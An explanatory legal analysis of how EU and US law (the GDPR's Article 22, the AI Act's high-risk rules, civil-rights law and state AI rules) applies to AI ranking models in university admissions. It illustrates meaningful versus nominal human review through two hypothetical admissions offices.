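Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities gives university admissions as an example of a significant effect. The word "solely" is difficult to apply because a university could have an employee approve every refusal and then say that a person decided.

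The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

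The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, noted that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved.

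The judgment applies most directly to a university that buys scores from a company. A university that calculates its own scores controls both the model and the final decision, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the Court is smaller. But it can't avoid Article 22 by having someone nominally approve the results. The data-protection authorities' guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the scores without influencing the result doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

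### Two admissions offices

Suppose two universities, Elmhaven and Karsby, each have 4,000 applicants for 400 places and buy scores from the same company. At Elmhaven, two officers read every file with the score beside it. At Karsby, a committee receives the applicants in order of score, checks for missing diplomas, and confirms the top 400 with a few changes.

| | Elmhaven rereads every file | Karsby confirms the order |
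|---|---|---|
| Refused among the 3,600 ranked below 400th | 3,510 (97.5%) | 3,596 (99.9%) |
| Refused among the top 400 | 90 (22.5%) | 4 (1%) |

Karsby is probably making automated decisions. Its committee members have the authority to change the order, but they don't look at the information that would give them a reason to. Elmhaven probably isn't, because its officers use the whole file and often reach a different result.

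The finding that decided the SCHUFA case, that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", is true of both offices, mainly because they have so few places. It therefore does little to distinguish them. Even if Elmhaven's officers had never seen the scores and the model were no better than chance, they would have refused about 90% of the lower-ranked applicants. Refusals among the top 400 are more useful for telling the offices apart.

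Even agreement rates can mislead, because officers who read all 4,000 files might still agree with an accurate model almost every time. The legal test is about reliance on the score, so a court would need other evidence, such as records of which files officers opened or what ratings they entered before seeing the score. A randomised comparison like the one by Lee and colleagues would be stronger evidence, but few universities are likely to have run one.

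A score can also decide some of an office's cases but not others. If a European medical school copied the Zucker School's screening, its committee would read the files in the upper groups and might make those decisions itself. If nobody opened the file of an applicant in the lowest group, the refusal would look much like the GDPR preamble's example of online recruitment "without any human intervention".

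### Exceptions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 prohibits this kind of automated decision in principle, so Karsby would break it even if no applicant complained. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Karsby would have trouble showing that automated decisions are necessary, because Elmhaven manages without them. Consent would also be doubtful, because applicants can't freely refuse if they have no other way of being considered.

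Authorisation by law suits central systems better. Denmark's Quota 1, for example, ranks applicants by their grades without anyone assessing them individually. A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards, and according to the CJEU these include at least the right to have a person intervene, to put one's case and to challenge the decision. (The French rulings on Parcoursup concerned a separate matter, what institutions must disclose about their selection.)

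In February 2025 the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a person who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula does not meet that requirement, though an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

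If Karsby's model ranks an applicant called Lucia 450th, a printout of a hundred decision trees would therefore not be an adequate explanation. It might be adequate to tell her that half a mark more in mathematics would have raised her to 390th. GRADE's reviewers received a similar explanation, but its applicants did not.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions, so Elmhaven might not owe Lucia one. This gives universities a reason to involve a person in the decision. Applicants whose files that person really reads get a human review but lose the right to an explanation of the score. If the person only appears to read the files, applicants may get neither the review nor the explanation, unless they can prove that the person didn't really read them.

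### The AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead lists uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including systems intended to determine access or admission to education at any level. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. A company can't make a ranking model low-risk by adding an instruction that a person must approve the results. Elmhaven and Karsby would therefore be using the same high-risk system, even though only Karsby appears to be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

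Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not considered high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions and meets one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance. A model that predicts whether an applicant will be admitted or will graduate profiles that applicant, so it is always high-risk.

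The exceptions matter more for tools that handle files without evaluating applicants. On its page *Education and vocational training*, the Commission exempts systems that translate documents, make files searchable, detect duplicate applications or sort applications into undergraduate and graduate. It places chatbots that answer general admission questions outside the category altogether. But a system that assesses transcripts and test scores to determine eligibility is high-risk. So is one that automatically decides who is eligible for a scholarship, because the money can determine whether someone can study.

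AI summaries like Syracuse's would be a difficult case in Europe. Extracting a list of courses and marks from a transcript resembles the Commission's exempt examples, but telling the reader that an applicant's grades "rose to mostly As" is closer to evaluating the person. Under the draft guidelines, a system isn't merely preparing for an assessment if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" also counts as more than a procedural task, and summarizing involves making that choice about every fact included or left out.

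A European university that copied Virginia Tech's AI essay reader would have a weaker case, even if it argued that the AI only checks a score a person has already given. The guidelines allow improvements such as clearer wording or flagged errors, but not a materially different result. Under the guidelines, a tool for detecting patterns also must not work out criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment, as a model trained on earlier readers' scores does.

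The Commission exempts tools that review a committee's decisions afterwards as a quality check. A university could use one to look for signs that its officers follow scores too closely. But in a recruitment example in its guidelines, the Commission treats evaluating recruiters' own personal characteristics as profiling. By the same reasoning, software that rated individual admissions officers on their tendency to defer to scores might itself be high-risk.

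The AI Act may not apply to systems that only carry out rules set entirely by people, because its preamble says the definition of AI should not cover them. The Parcoursup spreadsheet, which is behind many of France's rankings, is therefore probably not an AI system under the Act, although the GDPR still applies to it. By contrast, a small degree programme that trained a logistic regression on a few hundred past students would have to meet the Act's requirements.

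The guidelines are a draft. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators are still expected to follow them.

### The duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies and institutions that develop high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names.

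For Elmhaven, this might mean the supplier explains what a decile of 3 does and does not predict, warns that the model was trained on few applicants from some regions, and provides a button for recording disagreement. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the university to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A university that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

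Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it, since an officer who has completed training can still have only two minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the department's own rules created extra work for reviewers who disagreed with GRADE. The analysis also finds the awareness duty hard to enforce. A regulator can check much more easily whether Elmhaven's officers received a warning than whether they relied too much on the scores.

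Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to read every application. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for admissions. A university might therefore have trained staff who can overrule the model at any time and still reject thousands of applicants whose files no one has opened. The GDPR is more useful to those applicants than the AI Act.

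Under *Article 86* of the Act, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not the decision was fully automated, so Lucia could use it at both Elmhaven and Karsby if she thought the refusal had harmed her fundamental rights, for example through discrimination.

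### The postponement to 2027 and 2030

The requirements for high-risk admissions systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

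The Act will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that has lawfully supplied one copy of a ranking model before December 2027 can keep supplying the same design to other customers without meeting the new requirements. A private university could therefore use an old model indefinitely, unless its design changes significantly.

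KTH is a state university and had a model in use by 2024, so it would probably have until 2030 to comply. But such models need retraining on new data to stay accurate, and the regulation doesn't specify whether training the same software on another year's students is a significant change in design. If it is, many universities would lose the grace period in their first admissions cycle after the rules take effect. Otherwise, a model's ranking of applicants could change considerably without the model coming under the Act.

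### Race and federal civil-rights law

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions of this kind. Instead, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to ranking models at public universities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, also covers nearly all private universities. In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated these rules.

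Human review is a weak defence here. If a model gives applicants points for race and officers then read the highest-scoring files first, race has influenced the process even if a person makes every decision. A university that used the Zucker model of 2020–21, whose inputs included race, would now face an obvious legal challenge. Jinsook Lee and colleagues noted that removing race from the inputs might not be enough if the model still learns from decisions made under affirmative action.

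Close substitutes for race are harder to judge. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. The same opinion allows universities to consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if they connect it to a quality such as courage or determination. An admissions officer reading an essay can try to separate that quality from the applicant's race, but a language model trained on past essay scores might just learn to associate high marks with phrases that applicants of one race use more often.

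Whether a factor is lawful depends mostly on why the university chose it. If an analyst tested 50 variables and kept the ten that best restored the old racial balance, those choices would look like intentional discrimination. Using family income to help poorer applicants is easier to defend, even though income is correlated with race. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia public high school's admissions policy, which considered applicants' economic circumstances but not their race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. In stricter guidance issued in July 2025, the Justice Department warned that neutral criteria such as geography can be unlawful if an institution selects them as stand-ins for race.

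A model can also disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, for example by marking down applicants from schools with few advanced courses, many of whom are Black. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals who sue under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination, not just unequal effects. Federal agencies could still act on unequal effects under their own regulations, but in April 2025 an executive order made such cases a low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its rules on the subject. Title VI therefore gives little protection to an applicant harmed by a pattern that a model picked up by accident.

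### State rules in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, after complaints from industry and the federal government (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

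Colorado's new AI law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including those about education enrolment, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law could therefore apply to a university's ranking model, although the firm warns that regulators or courts may need to clarify the overlapping definitions. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the main duties as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the 2024 law's duty to actively prevent algorithmic discrimination.

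Influence can be material even when a person decides, so an office like Elmhaven's might be covered. It is less clear how much influence is enough. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the largest effect reasonably compatible with the data was about one percentage point. A university could call that tiny, but a rejected applicant could reply that it would raise someone's chances by a quarter. Neither could take the argument to court directly under this law, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, adds that the attorney general must usually first give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation.

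California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that use the technology for important decisions, including admission to an educational programme, must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

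By that definition, the regulations would cover Karsby but not Elmhaven, much as Article 22 would. But the privacy law behind the regulations generally covers for-profit businesses. The University of California, Stanford and Caltech are not such businesses, so the regulations apply to for-profit colleges and hardly any of the selective universities where ranking matters most. Even a for-profit college doesn't have to let applicants opt out if it uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the course, and has made sure that the technology works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

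### Professional guidance

For most American admissions offices, the most specific guidance comes from their own profession. In autumn 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide, urging colleges to use AI in ways that fit the profession's values of transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity.

The guide is voluntary. The association stopped enforcing its earlier ethics code after the Justice Department challenged parts of it under competition law. The guide's values are also so broad that each office has to work out the practical questions itself. A college could believe it was being transparent by announcing that AI "supports" its review, without telling applicants whether anyone reads the files that the model ranks lowest.

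### Whether oversight rules help

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, objects to how such rules rely on people. In a 2022 article, Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, since they often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and lets its developers and buyers blame whoever made the final decision.

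In admissions, the person blamed might be a part-time reader with 100 files a week. If a model undervalues applicants from rural schools, the university can point out that readers were free to overrule it, even though they saw one file at a time and had no way of noticing the pattern. Green would require the institution to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could then review that justification.

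Without a person who has the power to intervene, even an obvious error will stand. A model can't take a parent's death or a mistyped grade into account if it never received that information, however well its developers tested it. At St George's, a rule requiring someone to read every form would at least have given the applicants the program rejected a chance. The child-welfare staff who resisted wrong risk scores show that people sometimes use this power well.

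Green's criticism is strongest against rules that remove other protections when a person is involved. Article 22 and the California regulations work this way, and a university could take advantage of them by adding a reader who has too little time to disagree. The criticism applies less to the AI Act, because a ranking model remains high-risk whoever makes the decision, and its developer must also meet requirements on data and accuracy. But the Act doesn't require a university to show that its officers catch errors. To check this, a regulator could ask the university to have experienced staff read a random sample of rejected files without the scores and report how many of those applicants they would have admitted.
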